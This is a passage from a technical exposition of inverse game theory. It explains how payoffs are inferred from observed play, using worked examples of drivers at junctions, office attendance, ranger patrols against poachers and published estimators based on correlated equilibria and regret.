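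The analyst can sometimes test whether all groups play the same equilibrium. If each player's unobserved reasons for acting are private and unrelated to the other players' reasons, then under a single equilibrium the players' actions will be uncorrelated once the analyst accounts for observed circumstances. If different groups play different equilibria, actions within a group will be correlated. De Paula describes a study by Andrew Sweeting that applies this idea to radio stations. If stations in some cities tend to run their commercials at one time, and stations in other cities at another, the clustering suggests that stations want to coordinate. Data from several equilibria can therefore reveal something about payoffs that data from one equilibrium would not. But the stations' actions would also be correlated if the analyst missed a shared circumstance, such as a local sports broadcast.

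### What the players know about each other

The entry game so far assumes that each firm knows its rival's profits. If each firm knows something about its own profit that its rival doesn't, both may enter a town that supports only one, or both may stay out because each thinks the other might enter. An analyst who assumes full knowledge would then conclude from an empty town that even one shop would lose money there.

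Grieco (2013), in *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, studied how much this assumption matters when estimating how the arrival of a supercenter, such as a large Wal-Mart, within 20 miles affected local grocery stores. The data covered 4,803 rural American markets between 1998 and 2002, none with more than two grocery stores at a time. Grieco let part of each store's profit be public and part private, and placed no restrictions on equilibrium selection. The table gives 95% intervals for a store that is alone in a market with fewer than 3,000 people.

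| | Stores know each other's profits | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the store's value when a supercenter opens nearby | −10.7% to 2.5% | −18.7% to 9.3% |
| Change in its value when a local rival opens, with no supercenter nearby | −26.2% to −18.7% | −50.8% to −10.7% |
| Advantage of facing a supercenter instead of a local rival | 12.6% to 25.6% | −5.0% to 43.4% |

The store would clearly prefer the supercenter under the full-knowledge model, but only probably under the flexible model. The full-knowledge model leaves out the losses when two stores open by mistake in a market that can support only one, so it understates the harm a local rival might do. It also omits a possible benefit of the supercenter, which may discourage a local rival and make such mistakes less likely.

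The data ruled out the assumption that all unobserved differences in profit were private. They were consistent with none of this variation being private, but also with more than half of it being private. A model can therefore pass a statistical test even though its conclusions depend on an assumption the data do not support.

Grieco shows that, with the same α and δ as in the example above, the region with several equilibria shrinks and eventually disappears as private information makes firms less certain about each other. A firm's own private circumstances then matter more to its decision than what it expects its rival to do.

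### Towns with different driving customs

Suppose two towns each have a steep lane too narrow for two cars. The payoffs are the same as at the junction. Every driver in both towns values going first at t = 4 and makes logit choices with a precision of 1. By custom, the driver coming uphill goes first in one town, and the driver coming downhill goes first in the other. Both customs are quantal response equilibria of the same game.

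| Data | Uphill driver goes | Downhill driver goes | Inferred t |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 98.2% | 0.006% | 4.0 |
| Second town | 0.006% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Both towns pooled equally | 49.1% | 49.1% | 9.6 |

An analyst who pools the towns and assumes one equilibrium sees drivers who go about half the time and seem to expect the other driver to do the same. Only someone very keen to go first would take that risk, so the inferred t is more than twice the true value and describes an average driver found in neither town. A council that used this figure to decide whether to install a traffic light would greatly overestimate how much drivers mind waiting.

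The pooled record does contain evidence that drivers don't choose independently. If they did, and went 49.1% of the time, both would go in 24% of encounters, but in the data this almost never happens. An analyst who looks only at each driver's own choices would miss the discrepancy.

We can also estimate t by counting how often neither driver goes, even without knowing which town each recording came from. In both towns, this happens in 1.8% of encounters, because the driver with priority occasionally waits by mistake. The other driver almost never goes, so the odds of a driver with priority going are about 98.2 to 1.8. The natural logarithm of those odds is about 4, which is the correct t. This calculation assumes that every town has a custom about who goes first. The same payoffs also allow a third equilibrium, in which drivers in both directions go about a third of the time, and towns without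 a custom might follow it.

If the analyst knows where each recording was made, it is safer to estimate the choice probabilities separately for each town and assume only that the payoffs are the same across towns. That assumption may be wrong if people in one town honk at drivers who break the custom, because the payoffs then differ too. Customs can vary between neighbourhoods or between rush hour and the evening, so the analyst should also check for correlated choices within each town.

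## Collecting observations that reveal more

Ben's attendance at the office fits several sets of payoffs because the observer has only seen how he responds when Ann comes in on 80% of days. Those payoffs may predict different attendance for Ben if Ann comes in more or less often. To choose between them, the observer can look for or create a situation where their predictions differ.

### When Ann changes her schedule

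Suppose Ann's childcare changes and she now comes in on only 30% of days. Ben's log-odds of coming in become 0.3 · d1 + 0.7 · d2, where d1 is how much he prefers the office to home when Ann is there, and d2 is how much he prefers it when she isn't.

| Ben's payoff differences (d1, d2) | Ben's attendance when Ann comes in on 80% of days | When she comes in on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 73% | 73% |
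| (2, −3) | 73% | 18% |
| (0, 5) | 73% | 97% |

If Ben now comes in on 18% of days, his log-odds are −1.5. The observer has two equations, 0.8 · d1 + 0.2 · d2 = 1 and 0.3 · d1 + 0.7 · d2 = −1.5, whose only solution is d1 = 2 and d2 = −3, so Ben comes in for Ann's company. An employer thinking of moving Ann to another building can now predict that Ben would then come in on about 5% of days.

Two rates are enough because Ann has two actions. Wu and colleagues proved a general version for a leader with m actions and a follower with n actions who makes logit choices with a known precision. The follower has m(n − 1) unknown payoff differences, and each leader policy gives n − 1 equations, so m linearly independent policies determine them all.

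A large change in Ann's schedule gives a more precise estimate of d2 than a small one. With 400 mornings at each rate, the standard error of d2 is about 0.22, but it would have been about 1.1 if Ann had cut her attendance only to 70%.

The change also must not affect Ben's own reasons for coming in or staying home. A rail strike that keeps Ann at home makes Ben's journey harder too, so the observer could wrongly think he stayed home because she did. Ben needs time to notice the change. If he still expects Ann on 80% of days, he will keep coming in on 73% of days, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he doesn't care whether she is there.

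### The same driver under two conventions

The driver who would rather keep left presents a similar problem. The driver's choices imply that keeping right is better by 9 where everyone else keeps right, and that keeping left is better by 11 where everyone else keeps left. If the value of matching the others, m, and the preference for the left, l, simply add, then

m − l = 9

m + l = 11

so m is 10 and l is 1. The observer has used both observations to find two unknowns and has nothing left with which to test the assumption that they add. If traffic is faster in the second country, matching might be worth 9 in one country and 11 in the other, and the driver might not care about the left at all.

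The estimate also needs a lot of data, because the driver rarely makes a mistake in either country. With 1,000 trips in each, the standard error of l is about 0.6. On a private track with no other cars, the driver would keep left on 62% of trips, and 1,000 trips would give a standard error of only about 0.13. The track would also test the assumption, since l should come out at 1 again.

### Waiting for a change or causing one

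Some changes happen without the observer's help, such as when people get new colleagues, governments change traffic rules, or penalties rise or fall. Changes that affect only one player's costs are especially useful, as differences in distance to the job were in the study of California paving contracts. Regrouping the same people with new partners can also help separate altruism from self-interest.

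When a change happens naturally, the people involved face real stakes, and nobody is acting for the observer's benefit. But the observer can't choose the change, and it may not help distinguish between the explanations in question. It may also bring other changes with it, as the rail strike does.

An observer who takes part in the interaction can choose what to test. At the narrow junction, three models explained why drivers go 20% of the time. The observer could distinguish between them by sending in the automated car that always gives way, once drivers had learned to recognise it. Drivers would then go every time under the Nash model and 68% of the time under QRE. Level-1 drivers would still go 20% of the time, because they expect the other car to act at random whatever it does. The test is safe, and the predictions differ so much that a few dozen encounters should be enough.

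### Why watching one policy can fail

The leader in a Stackelberg game may not need to know the follower's exact reward. A ranger service only needs to know enough about poachers to plan good patrols. Bergerault and colleagues call this goal strategic identifiability. They measure how far the leader falls short of it by

loss(μ̂) = max_μ J(μ) − J(μ̂)

where J(μ) is the leader's average payoff from policy μ once the follower has responded to it, and μ̂ is the policy that looks best under the learned reward. The Nash gap holds the other player's policy fixed, whereas this loss allows for the follower's reaction.

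As an earlier section explained, a leader who observes responses to only one policy may not learn enough to plan, however many responses the leader records. The proof constructs two followers who behave identically under that policy. For example, suppose rangers use patrol schedule A on half of days and schedule B on the other half, and a poacher goes north or south. One type of poacher prefers north by 0.5 under A and south by 0.5 under B, while the other type has the opposite preferences. Under this mix, both types are indifferent and go north half the time.

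The rangers want poachers to go north, where there are few animals. If the precision is 2, using A every day sends the first type north 73% of the time and the second type only 27%. Using B every day does the reverse. Under the half-and-half mix, both types go north 50% of the time, so even a million observations would not help the rangers choose between A and B. Keeping the mix is safe, but it sends poachers north 23 percentage points less often than the better choice for their type would.

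Bergerault and colleagues show that a pair like this exists for any mix the rangers might watch. This is a worst case, and many real followers would be easier to learn about. Trying a second mix would distinguish the two types. With A on three-quarters of days, the first type would go north 62% of the time and the second type 38%.

### Choosing the next policy

Bergerault and colleagues designed an algorithm that chooses which policies the leader tries. It assumes that the follower makes logit choices with known precision β and that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. After a warm-up that covers a range of policies, the leader repeatedly fits the weights to all the responses so far, finds the policy whose response should be most informative, and uses it once.

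The algorithm measures how informative a policy is by its Fisher information, which describes how strongly the probabilities of the follower's responses depend on the weights:

I(μ) = β² · Cov[ψ_μ(b)]

Here ψ_μ(b) lists the average amount of each feature that the follower gets from action b against policy μ, and the covariance is taken over the follower's predicted responses. The leader picks the policy that maximises the trace of G⁻¹ · I(μ), where G is the total information from earlier rounds. Multiplying by G⁻¹ favours policies that test combinations of weights the leader still knows little about.

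Ann could use the same rule to learn about Ben. If she had data only from coming in on 80% of days, and her current estimate were (2, −3), she would follow the rule by coming in on about 24% of days next. She would learn less by staying away completely, even though that is a bigger change, because Ben would then be at home on 95% of days, and an almost certain response is not very informative.

After K rounds of this kind, the leader's loss is at most of the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. Bergerault and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on K. For any algorithm, there is a game in which the expected loss is at least

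(R_max / 44) · √(d / K)

where R_max is the leader's largest possible payoff, d is at least 32 and K is at least 4d. In this game, the follower responds slightly to one of the leader's d actions, and the leader has to find out which. With 32 features and 3,200 responses, the minimum loss is only about 0.2% of R_max.

A practical weakness of the guarantee is that the warm-up it requires grows exponentially with the product of the precision and the maximum size of the weights, because a very consistent follower rarely reveals anything about the actions it likes less.

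### Patrols in a simulated park

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. The simulation represents the park as a 5-by-5 grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher picks an accessible cell by logit choice. The features are a cell's value to the poacher, the share of the cell that the patrol covers, and the product of the two. The true weights are 1, 0 and −2/3, so full coverage removes two-thirds of a cell's value.

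The researchers collected 1,600 poacher actions in each of 50 runs. They compared the algorithm with random patrols and with methods that use observations of rangers who already follow a fixed equilibrium policy. They then gave the rangers ten new objectives, such as protecting different cells, without collecting more data. The algorithm did about as well as the best alternative on the original task. On the new objectives, it clearly outperformed the fixed-policy methods and also beat random patrols.

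The theoretical warm-up for this park would be around 100,000 responses, before including constants and logarithmic factors. The researchers used 50 in one version and none in another, and the choice made little difference.

With only three weights and 23 possible responses, watching a single patrol policy would normally satisfy the rank condition. The experiment therefore shows that choosing policies well makes learning more efficient, but it doesn't test the case where one policy can never be enough.

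A smaller simulation shows why random exploration can be wasteful. Only one of the leader's many actions affects the follower. That action earns the leader 0.88 on average, compared with 0.75 for any other, but the leader can learn this only by trying it. The algorithm quickly concentrated on that action, and its advantage over random policies grew as the researchers added more actions that don't affect the follower.

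### Telling types of driver apart

On a road, the leader's action is a whole trajectory. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, simplify the problem by assuming that the follower is one of a few known types. The leader predicts how each type would respond to a trajectory, then chooses the trajectory that makes the two most similar responses as different as possible. For types i and j, the difference is

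D(i, j) = Σ_t (ξᵢ(t) − ξⱼ(t))ᵀ · [Λᵢ(t)⁻¹ + Λⱼ(t)⁻¹] · (ξᵢ(t) − ξⱼ(t))

where ξᵢ(t) is the average position and velocity expected from type i at time t, and Λᵢ(t) is the covariance around that average. A gap of one metre therefore counts for more when the driver's movements are predictable.

Ward and colleagues ran two simulated games 100 times each. In a pursuit game, the leader controlled three small robots and had to find out which one the follower was chasing. The method sent the robots in different directions, and the leader's beliefs came orders of magnitude closer to the truth than with random trajectories. In a driving game, an assistant suggested a trajectory to a driver who might follow it, drive more slowly, or drive faster. The method had a significant advantage only after the first six seconds, when many merges are already over, partly because the edges of the road limited what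 the assistant could suggest. The model also leaves out collision avoidance, so it would need major changes before a car could use it to probe other drivers.

In another driving simulation, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that a car achieved better overall results when it probed a human driver than when it learned passively. The paper assumes that the driver does not adapt to the car.

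Human drivers also probe each other. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) modelled drivers who make small changes of speed or position to signal what they want and to find out what the other driver wants. On NGSIM, a dataset of American traffic recordings, their model predicted lane changes that drivers had to make with up to 20% less error than a model without communication. An observer who ignores such probing might mistake a driver's brief move towards the next lane for indecision or a preference for small gaps.

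### Recommendations and payments

An outside observer can influence what players expect of one another. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) study a moderator, such as a route-planning service, that privately recommends an action to each person and sees who follows the advice. Everyone knows the probabilities behind the recommendations, so each person's own recommendation gives a clue about what the others will do. The moderator learns little if the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, because everyone is content to follow them, and learns more from advice that somebody may want to reject.

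Suppose an office app tells Ben to stay at home, and he can work out the chance that it has told Ann to come in. If going in rather than staying at home is worth 2 to him when Ann is there and −3 when she isn't, he prefers to ignore the advice when that chance is above 60%. The app can find this threshold by binary search, starting at 50% and halving the remaining range each time. Seven steps narrow it to within one percentage point. A threshold of 60% means that, compared with staying at home, Ben loses 1.5 times as much by going in without Ann as he gains by going in with her.

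Alanqary and colleagues proved that a moderator can learn most games this way, up to the scale of each person's payoffs and constants that don't affect their choices. The proof assumes that people have some chance of choosing each action that is at least as good as the recommended one, but never choose a worse one. Ordinary logit choice allows mistakes in both directions, so one careless trip to the office could mislead the app about Ben's threshold. The method also requires that no action is always at least as good as another. If Ben's payoff differences were (1, 1), he would reject the advice to stay at home at every probability, and the app would never find a threshold.

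If people always choose their best action, the moderator learns less, because it never sees which other actions would also have been improvements. Alanqary and colleagues give a four-action example in which two different sets of payoffs produce the same best response to every recommendation.

The number of recommendation schemes needed is on the order of n · m · M · log(1/ε), where n is the number of people, m is the number of actions each has, M is the number of combinations of everyone's actions, and ε is the permitted error. With five actions each, n · m · M is 250 for two drivers and nearly 500 million for ten. Alanqary and colleagues therefore also offer a less demanding method for a moderator that only wants people to follow its advice. The moderator guesses the payoffs, recommends a correlated equilibrium for that guess, and uses each rejection to rule out some of the remaining possible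 payoffs. People's total incentive to reject the advice then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Payments give the observer more control. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that an observer who can send signals and pay players for their actions can learn everyone's payoffs to any desired accuracy, in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game. The players only have to learn well enough to do about as well in the long run as they would with the best fixed action. Payments can also set the scale of the payoffs. If paying Ben $10 to stay home makes him come in on exactly half of days, the office is worth $10 more to him than home on an average day.

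### Costs, risks and deception

A probe can cause harm before the observer learns anything from it. Suppose that, at the junction, the automated car goes half the time instead of 20% of the time. Until other drivers adjust, both cars will go in 10% of encounters, up from 4%, and both will have to brake hard each time. A company could run this test in a simulator, but drivers may take more risks there than on a real road.

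In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) have the leader choose actions that balance learning about the follower against keeping the leader's own costs low. In simulations with quadratic costs, this leader reached the best policy faster than one that did not explore. But the method accounts only for the leader's costs, and in driving, a dangerous test also puts the other driver at risk.

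Wu and colleagues note that people may misjudge the probabilities in a randomised policy, and that a platform or government may not be allowed to keep changing its prices or rules. They recommend trying each of the leader's actions on its own for long enough to measure the follower's response accurately. In their simulations, ten policies observed many times each gave better estimates than hundreds or thousands observed a few times each. They suggest mixing an action with others if the follower almost always responds to it in the same way.

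The probe may also change people's behaviour. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that a vehicle that interacts with its driver helps shape the behaviour it observes, so findings about drivers depend on how researchers obtained the observations. A driver who knows that a car is testing reactions may respond differently from one who thinks it is trying to merge.

Some people have a reason to mislead the observer. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes followers who know that the leader is gathering information and imitate someone with different payoffs. A poacher could avoid the best hunting ground while patrols are being tested, so that the rangers later leave it unguarded. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a follower can always compute the most profitable false payoffs in polynomial time. More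 data would not expose such a follower, because the behaviour is consistent with the false payoffs.

The risk of being misled depends on how often the two sides meet. A driver who will meet an automated car only once has little to gain from misleading it, since most of the benefit would go to other drivers. A poacher who returns to the same park every week has much more to gain.

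## Estimating payoffs from one-shot and repeated games

Once the observer has a record of play, estimating the payoffs takes six steps:

1. Choose features that players might care about, and write each payoff as a weighted sum of them.
2. Choose a solution concept, and write down the conditions under which nobody gains by deviating.
3. Choose a loss, a number that measures how badly a set of weights breaks those conditions.
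4. Add a rule that excludes trivial answers, such as weights of zero.
5. Search for the weights with the smallest loss.
6. Report how far the weights could move and still fit.

### A thousand encounters at a junction

Suppose an observer records 1,000 encounters between similar drivers at an unmarked junction, with these invented counts.

| | Driver B goes | Driver B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A goes** | 40 | 360 |
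| **Driver A waits** | 360 | 240 |

The observer chooses two features. Going first while the other driver waits has a payoff of v, and braking hard because both went has a payoff of −c. Waiting has a payoff of 0. Unlike in the earlier junction example, the observer doesn't know v or c.

Each driver goes 40% of the time. If they chose independently, both would go in 16% of encounters, but this happens in only 4%. Drivers may be taking a cue from eye contact or from who arrived slightly earlier, so the observer assumes a correlated equilibrium. When a driver went, the other driver also went 10% of the time. When a driver waited, the other went 60% of the time. Nobody gains by deviating if

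0.9v − 0.1c ≥ 0 (drivers who went would not do better by waiting)

0.4v − 0.6c ≤ 0 (drivers who waited would not do better by going)

Together, these conditions put c/v between 2/3 and 9. A natural loss function is the average amount a driver could gain by deviating. It is zero throughout this range. If v were 1 and c were 12, the 40% of drivers who went could each gain 0.3 by waiting, so the loss would be 0.12.

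The observer has to calculate these gains from the frequencies rather than judge each encounter with hindsight, because a driver who waited did not know that the other would wait too. With hindsight, the two drivers' combined gain would average 0.48v + 0.08c per encounter. If the observer fixed v at 1, the loss would be smallest at c = 0, as if drivers didn't mind braking hard. If the observer made v and c add up to 1, the loss would be smallest at v = 0, as if drivers didn't care about going first.

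The limits on c/v also have sampling error. The 95% interval is 0.58 to 0.77 for the lower limit and 6.5 to 12.4 for the upper limit. The upper limit is less precise because it depends on the 40 encounters in which both drivers went. A cautious report would therefore give a range for c/v of about 0.6 to 12.

### How the normalisation changes the answer

As in the earlier examples, payoffs of zero fit the observed behaviour and the overall scale is arbitrary, so the observer needs a normalisation, such as making the weights add up to 1. The normalisation does not affect the range of c/v, but it can affect which value the observer picks within it. The table shows the estimates from taking the midpoint of the unknown weight's range under three normalisations.

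| Normalisation | Value of going first, v | Cost of braking hard, c | c/v |
|---|---|---|---|
| c is 10 | 8.1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| v and c add up to 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| v is 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The choice matters at a new junction where other drivers go 30% of the time, whatever the driver does. Going is then worthwhile only if c/v is below 2.3, so the first two estimates predict that the driver will go and the third that the driver will wait. The counts don't determine which prediction is right, because they show only that drivers go when the other's chance of going is 10% and wait when it is 60%.

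A normalisation can also fail to exclude trivial answers. Suppose a firm's profit depends on a base price and a unit cost, both unknown. If the observer only requires the two to add up to 1, both could be 0.5 and cancel out, leaving a profit of zero whatever the firm does.

### Predicting behaviour without choosing payoffs

Waugh and colleagues avoid choosing a single set of payoffs by predicting behaviour directly. They start from regret, the average gain from replacing one action with another. At the junction, the regret for going instead of waiting is 0.04c − 0.36v, and the regret for waiting instead of going is 0.24v − 0.36c. Their main requirement is that

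largest regret under the predicted behaviour ≤ largest regret under the recorded behaviour, for every possible set of weights

If a prediction broke this rule for the players' true weights, they would have more reason to abandon the predicted behaviour than the behaviour they chose.

The rule covers infinitely many weights, but Waugh and colleagues proved it equivalent to a finite list of linear conditions. Each deviation changes the average amount of every feature, and these changes form a vector. For every deviation, the vector under the predicted behaviour must be a weighted average of the vectors under the recorded behaviour. The predictions that meet these conditions form the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope, which always contains the recorded behaviour and usually infinitely many alternatives.

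From this set, the method picks the prediction σ with the highest entropy, −Σ σ(a) · log σ(a), which spreads probability as evenly over the outcomes a as the conditions allow. This prediction has the smallest worst-case error of any in the set, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The calculation also produces weights that Waugh and colleagues interpret as utilities, but each possible deviation has its own weights, so they don't form a single payoff function.

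The method can also predict behaviour in a new game with the same features. Suppose a second junction has slower traffic, so braking is half as hard when both drivers go. Any c/v from 2/3 to 9 fits the first junction, so the prediction for the second junction must be an equilibrium for every value in that range.

| Outcome | First junction, recorded | Second junction, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 4% | 8.7% |
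| Only one goes | 72% | 78.3% |
| Both wait | 24% | 13.0% |

For weights outside that range, regrets under the prediction can be up to about 9% larger than at the first junction. Waugh and colleagues' rule for new games permits this because it lets regrets grow by a constant factor. If no prediction satisfies the conditions, they allow small violations but penalize them.

The prediction still depends on the preference for evenness, which is a cautious choice but not something the drivers revealed. A council also cannot use it to determine whether drivers would welcome a traffic light, because that depends on how much they value going first.

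### Games with many players

With 20 players and two actions each, a full payoff table has more than a million entries per player. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, studied games whose structure allows payoffs to be described with far fewer numbers. For example, if each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three neighbours, 16 entries per player are enough.

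Traffic has a similar structure in a congestion game, where each driver chooses a route and the delay on a road depends only on how many drivers use it. With 50 drivers and 10 roads, there are at most 500 unknown delays. To check whether a driver would gain by switching routes, the observer needs the probability of each possible number of other drivers on each road, which can be calculated by adding drivers one at a time, without listing every combination of routes. Each requirement that a driver not gain by switching is then a linear inequality in the unknown delays.

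Kuleshov and Schrijvers proved that a linear program can find suitable payoffs in polynomial time for this and several other families of games. Finding payoffs that explain a Nash equilibrium can therefore be much easier than computing the equilibrium. If some roads are closed on certain days, the observer can add the conditions from each day to the same program, which narrows the range of possible payoffs. If no payoffs satisfy all the conditions, that is evidence against the model.

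Kuleshov and Schrijvers rule out all-zero payoffs by requiring the unknown values to add up to 1. In games between neighbours, however, equal values for every outcome also satisfy these conditions. They suggest avoiding this by choosing the non-negative values with the highest entropy, but equal values have the highest entropy, so this would select them. Another condition in their paper excludes equal values by requiring that at least one change of action alter the player's payoff in some situation.

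The problem becomes NP-hard if the observer doesn't know the structure, such as who is whose neighbour, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist. In the proof, a hidden link connects a fixed player to one of three others each day. A linked player must strictly prefer the action they took that day, so nobody can be linked on two days when they acted differently. Choosing links without such a clash amounts to solving 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be hard. Over 30 days, there are about 206 trillion combinations of links.

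This worst-case result depends on the structure changing from day to day. If the structure stays the same and the observer has a short list of candidate structures, the observer can solve one linear program for each.

### When no payoffs fit exactly

With noisy data, there may be no weights that make every observation an exact equilibrium. The observer can then look for weights that leave the players little to gain by deviating. Goktas and colleagues treat this as a contest in which one side chooses the weights to minimise the players' total gain and the other chooses deviations to maximise it. For games with a payoff table, their algorithm alternates small steps by each side. It needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring the total gain within ε of the minimum.

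An extended version also searches for an equilibrium that would reproduce the observations. It predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method, but a good fit does not confirm the inferred payoffs.

The opposite problem occurs when many weights fit. In *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) choose the incenter, the direction that makes the largest possible angle with the nearest boundary of the feasible set. Observations determine the boundaries, so the incenter is least likely to become infeasible when the data change slightly. At the junction, the boundaries are at 34° and 84°. The incenter is halfway between them, at 59°, which gives a c/v of 1.6.

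This rule's estimate depends on the units. If the observer measured braking in units a tenth of the size, the incenter would give a c/v of 4.2 after conversion back to the original units. Putting the features on comparable scales first therefore makes sense, although there may be no obvious way to compare a second saved with a hard stop.

Cui and colleagues also turned the rule into a loss that works when actions are continuous or when no weights fit exactly. They tested it on simulated markets in which two firms set prices or three firms choose quantities. For each market, they used 50 sets of true weights and 500 equilibria per set.

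| Average error | Best incenter method | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, firms setting prices | 0.663 | 0.979 |
| Weights, firms choosing quantities | 0.562 | 1.089 |
| Predicted quantities | 1.245 | 3.203 |

The best incenter method also used knowledge of how the firms' incentives change with their actions, but a version without this knowledge also beat the older methods. The remaining errors are large. If the researchers scaled the weights to length one before comparing them, an error of 0.562 corresponds to an angle of 33° between the estimated and true weights. Noise can't explain this gap, because the data were equilibria computed from the true weights. On a simulated road network with 76 links, the researchers could compare their methods only with random guessing, because the older methods were impractical.

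### Why noise can flatten the payoffs

Many methods for continuous actions use variational inequalities. At an equilibrium, no player can increase their payoff by slightly changing their action in any permitted direction, so these methods look for weights that make the payoff slopes satisfy this condition at the recorded actions. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, show that these methods can fail badly when the recorded actions are noisy.

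Suppose a firm can produce any quantity x between 0 and 1, and its profit is x − x². Its best quantity is 0.5, but the observer records 0.4. The firm would gain only 0.01 by moving to 0.5. The variational-inequality loss takes the slope at 0.4, which is 0.2, and assumes profit keeps rising at that rate until x reaches 1. This gives a loss of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is 12 times the true gain. The estimator can reduce this loss by choosing weights that make the profit curve nearly flat. The firm then seems to care little about how much it produces, and the model predicts its behaviour poorly.

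Feik and colleagues use the actual gain from each player's best deviation:

ℓ_sub(θ) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ max_xᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢʲ; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂ʲ; θ)]

Here x̂ʲ is the recorded actions in observation j, N is the number of observations, θ is the weights, and Uᵢ is player i's payoff. For each observation, this is the same total gain that Goktas and colleagues minimise. Feik and colleagues add an analysis of noisy data and a bound on prediction error:

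(μ − L/2) · ℓ_pred ≤ ℓ_sub ≤ ℓ_VI

where ℓ_VI is the variational-inequality loss and ℓ_pred is the squared distance from the recorded actions to the nearest equilibrium the weights predict. The number μ measures how strongly the players' combined incentives push them back towards equilibrium, and L is the greatest curvature of any player's payoff in their own action. If μ is greater than L/2, a small loss guarantees accurate predictions. If it isn't, this bound gives no guarantee.

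To minimise the loss, a computer finds each player's best response to the others' recorded actions. It then adjusts the weights according to the difference in features between the best responses and the actions the players took, and repeats both steps. This does not require solving for an equilibrium. If payoffs are weighted sums of features, the loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

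Feik and colleagues compared the two losses in simulated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and a larger total supply lowers the price. Each of the 20 firms could sell in only some of the seven markets. The researchers created 50 games with random costs and demand, gave each method 20 noisy equilibria per game, and tested its predictions under 50 new sets of market conditions.

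Without noise, both methods predicted almost perfectly. The variational-inequality method's errors rose sharply once the noise exceeded about 5% of the overall size of the firms' output. Its estimate of μ dropped sharply at about the same point, as expected if the method was flattening the payoffs. The new method's errors grew much more slowly. With noisy data, more observations improved the new method but made the variational-inequality method worse.

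The new loss has this advantage only when a player's payoff is curved in their own action. Feik and colleagues prove that the two losses are identical when payoffs are linear. This includes games with a payoff table, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of their own actions. Switching to the new loss would therefore not help with the junction.

### Two estimators for go-or-wait games

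Aguirre Salazar and colleagues developed two estimators for games with two players and two actions each. One assumes that the players are in a correlated equilibrium. In these games, the set of correlated equilibria depends on only one ratio of payoff differences for each player, which is c/v in the junction game. The set forms a shape with five corners, and every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of those corners. In a go-or-wait game, one particular driver always goes first at each of two corners, and a third corner is the Nash equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. Of the remaining two, one rules out both drivers going and the other rules out both waiting. The estimator searches for the payoff weights and the mixture that together make the recorded outcomes most likely.

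The other estimator uses the logit-response process described earlier, where each player reacts to the other's last action. It calculates the long-run frequency of each outcome, then finds the weights and precisions that best match the record. The researchers compared both estimators with an earlier linear program from *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings* (Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues, 2013). That method is also called ICE, but unlike Waugh and colleagues' method of the same name, it estimates payoff parameters.

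The first test used a synthetic go-or-wait game, and the second used an intersection in the traffic simulator SUMO, where payoffs depended on the cars' speeds and distances. In both tests, the outcomes came from the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. The table shows the average absolute error in the weights.

| Game and estimator | 500 outcomes | 1,000 outcomes | 2,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
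| Go-or-wait, correlated equilibrium | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Go-or-wait, logit response | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 |
| Go-or-wait, linear program | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
| Intersection, correlated equilibrium | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Intersection, logit response | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| Intersection, linear program | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The correlated-equilibrium estimator recovered the weights most accurately and came closest to the true outcome frequencies, but the data matched its assumptions. Simple guesses also recover the weights fairly well. In the go-or-wait game, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so setting every weight to 0.5 would give an error of 0.15. At the intersection, one feature had a weight of at least 0.9 for both drivers. Putting all the weight on that feature would give an error of 0.020, so the estimator's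 error of 0.017 mainly shows that it found the dominant feature.

In a third test, a signal privately told each driver what to do. The correlated-equilibrium estimator predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, and the linear program 41.8%. In the last test, the simulated drivers had no signal, and Aguirre Salazar and colleagues report that both of these methods matched the behaviour poorly. The logit estimator predicted 72.6% of actions correctly, whether the researchers fixed both precisions at 1 or estimated them as 1 and 3, though the estimated precisions matched the overall frequencies more closely. The correlated-equilibrium estimator still correctly indicated that the drivers weren't coordinating, because it put all its weight on the equilibrium in which they randomise independently.

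Maximum likelihood doesn't remove the ambiguity when every encounter has the same payoffs. At the junction with 1,000 encounters, every c/v from 2/3 to 9 allows a correlated equilibrium that matches the counts exactly, so all these values have the same likelihood. The logit estimator has a similar problem because its long-run frequencies depend only on how often each player goes, leaving two numbers from which to estimate at least four unknowns. This may help explain why its error jumped to 0.433 with 1,000 outcomes, although Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the jump to a high estimated precision that made the method more sensitive to sampling noise.

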